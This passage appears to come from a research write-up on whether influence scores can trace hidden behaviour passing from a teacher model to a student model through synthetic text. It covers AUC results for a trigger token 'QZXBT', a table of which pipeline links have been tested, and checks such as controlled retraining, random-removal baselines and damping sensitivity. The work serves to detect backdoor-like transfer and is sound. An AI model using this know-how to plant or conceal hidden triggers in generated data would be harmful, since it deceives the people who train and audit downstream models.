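The similarity scores did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size, which ignores the behavior, did about as well. Both methods found the steps at which the model was learning something. Within the early steps, neither was much better than chance at picking out the rewarded rollouts. This was partly inevitable because the logs held only one gradient per step, shared by all of that step's rollouts.

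Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each new rollout from a saved checkpoint and tested whether the scores ranked rollouts with the behavior above those without it, after correcting for each rollout's fluency. Similarity to the behavior gave AUCs of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 for the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance. When the seed-1 model generated a fresh set of rollouts, its AUC dropped from 0.624 to 0.526. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the scores detect the behavior or that they do little better than chance.

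The most promising result concerned single tokens. The gradient of the trigger tokens pointed toward the behavior for all three seeds when Nautiyal defined the behavior using QZXBT in the model's real responses. When Nautiyal instead placed QZXBT at the start of a reply, the alignment was near zero or negative. This is another reason for a chain to compute student-side scores for each token and to measure the behavior in contexts where the student shows it.

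### Which links have been tested

No published experiment appears to have tested a complete chained estimate by retraining, though existing tests cover parts of the process. A full test would require computing the influence scores, removing some of the teacher's training data, retraining the teacher, generating new text, training a new student on it, and comparing the change in the student's behavior with the prediction.

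| Part of the pipeline | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Teacher data to teacher | Many single-stage retraining tests, with results from near zero to almost perfect |
| Teacher's weights to student, through text | Thrush and colleagues trained generators with the gradient but did not check individual scores |
| Synthetic text to student | Fan and colleagues compared the scores of subsets with the accuracy of students that trained on them |
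| Two training stages, without generated text | Chen and colleagues, and the tests of SOURCE, compared scores with retraining |
| Teacher data to student, through generated text | Tang and colleagues edited documents and reran both stages but computed no influence scores |

Tang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether chained scores predict the loss of transfer. The remaining step is to compute those scores for their documents about bears and compare them with the loss.

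### Checks to run before trusting a score

The most informative check is to run a scaled-down copy of the pipeline, with models small enough to train dozens of times. The investigator computes chained scores, removes groups of teacher examples with high, low and near-zero scores, and reruns the pipeline. The copy should preserve the relationship between the two models' starting weights, because hidden preferences pass much less reliably between models that start from different weights. The investigator can also remove a quarter, half and all of each group. If the effect grows in proportion to the amount removed, the linear approximation is adequate at that scale. If most of the effect appears only when the whole group is removed, redundancy is the likely cause.

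The number of runs needed to detect the effect of removing a group depends on how much the measurement varies between runs. If removing the group changes the measurement by one standard deviation of that variation, about 16 runs with the group and 16 without give an 80% chance of detecting the change. A change half as large needs about 63 of each for the same chance.

Using several generation seeds per teacher shows how much of the noise comes from sampling, but it can't replace training several teachers. Suppose the teacher's training contributes a variance of 1, and generation and student training together add another 1. The average over sixteen students then has a variance of 0.31 if they come from four teachers, compared with 0.125 if each student has a different teacher.

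The student's behavior may change simply because the teacher had less data, so every removal also needs to be compared with removing the same number of random examples, of similar length and from similar sources. Nautiyal's control suggests also comparing it with removing teacher examples ranked by gradient size alone. A related check is to shuffle the student-side scores among the synthetic examples and recompute the chain, though no one has published this check for a chain. If the same teacher examples still rank highest, the ranking reflects their general effect on the teacher's writing and not the behavior in question.

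Damping deserves its own test because it can reverse a score. Suppose a teacher example's score has two parts, one from a nearly flat direction of the loss and one from a steep direction:

$$\frac{0.002}{0.001 + \lambda} - \frac{1}{1 + \lambda}$$

Raising the damping $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 changes the score from +0.82 to −0.81. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduces the linear and numerical errors but moves the estimate further from actual retraining, so no setting is best on all three measures. A chain has two damping values, one for each Hessian. Trying three values for each gives nine rankings of the teacher's examples, and an example near the top of only one or two is a poor candidate for a compute-intensive retraining run.

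An investigator who cannot rerun the teacher's original training can instead continue training the finished teacher with and without the suspect data. Wei and colleagues recommend subtracting the change that comes from further training alone and averaging over several random orders of the data. The investigator can then train one set of students on text from each of the two resulting teachers.
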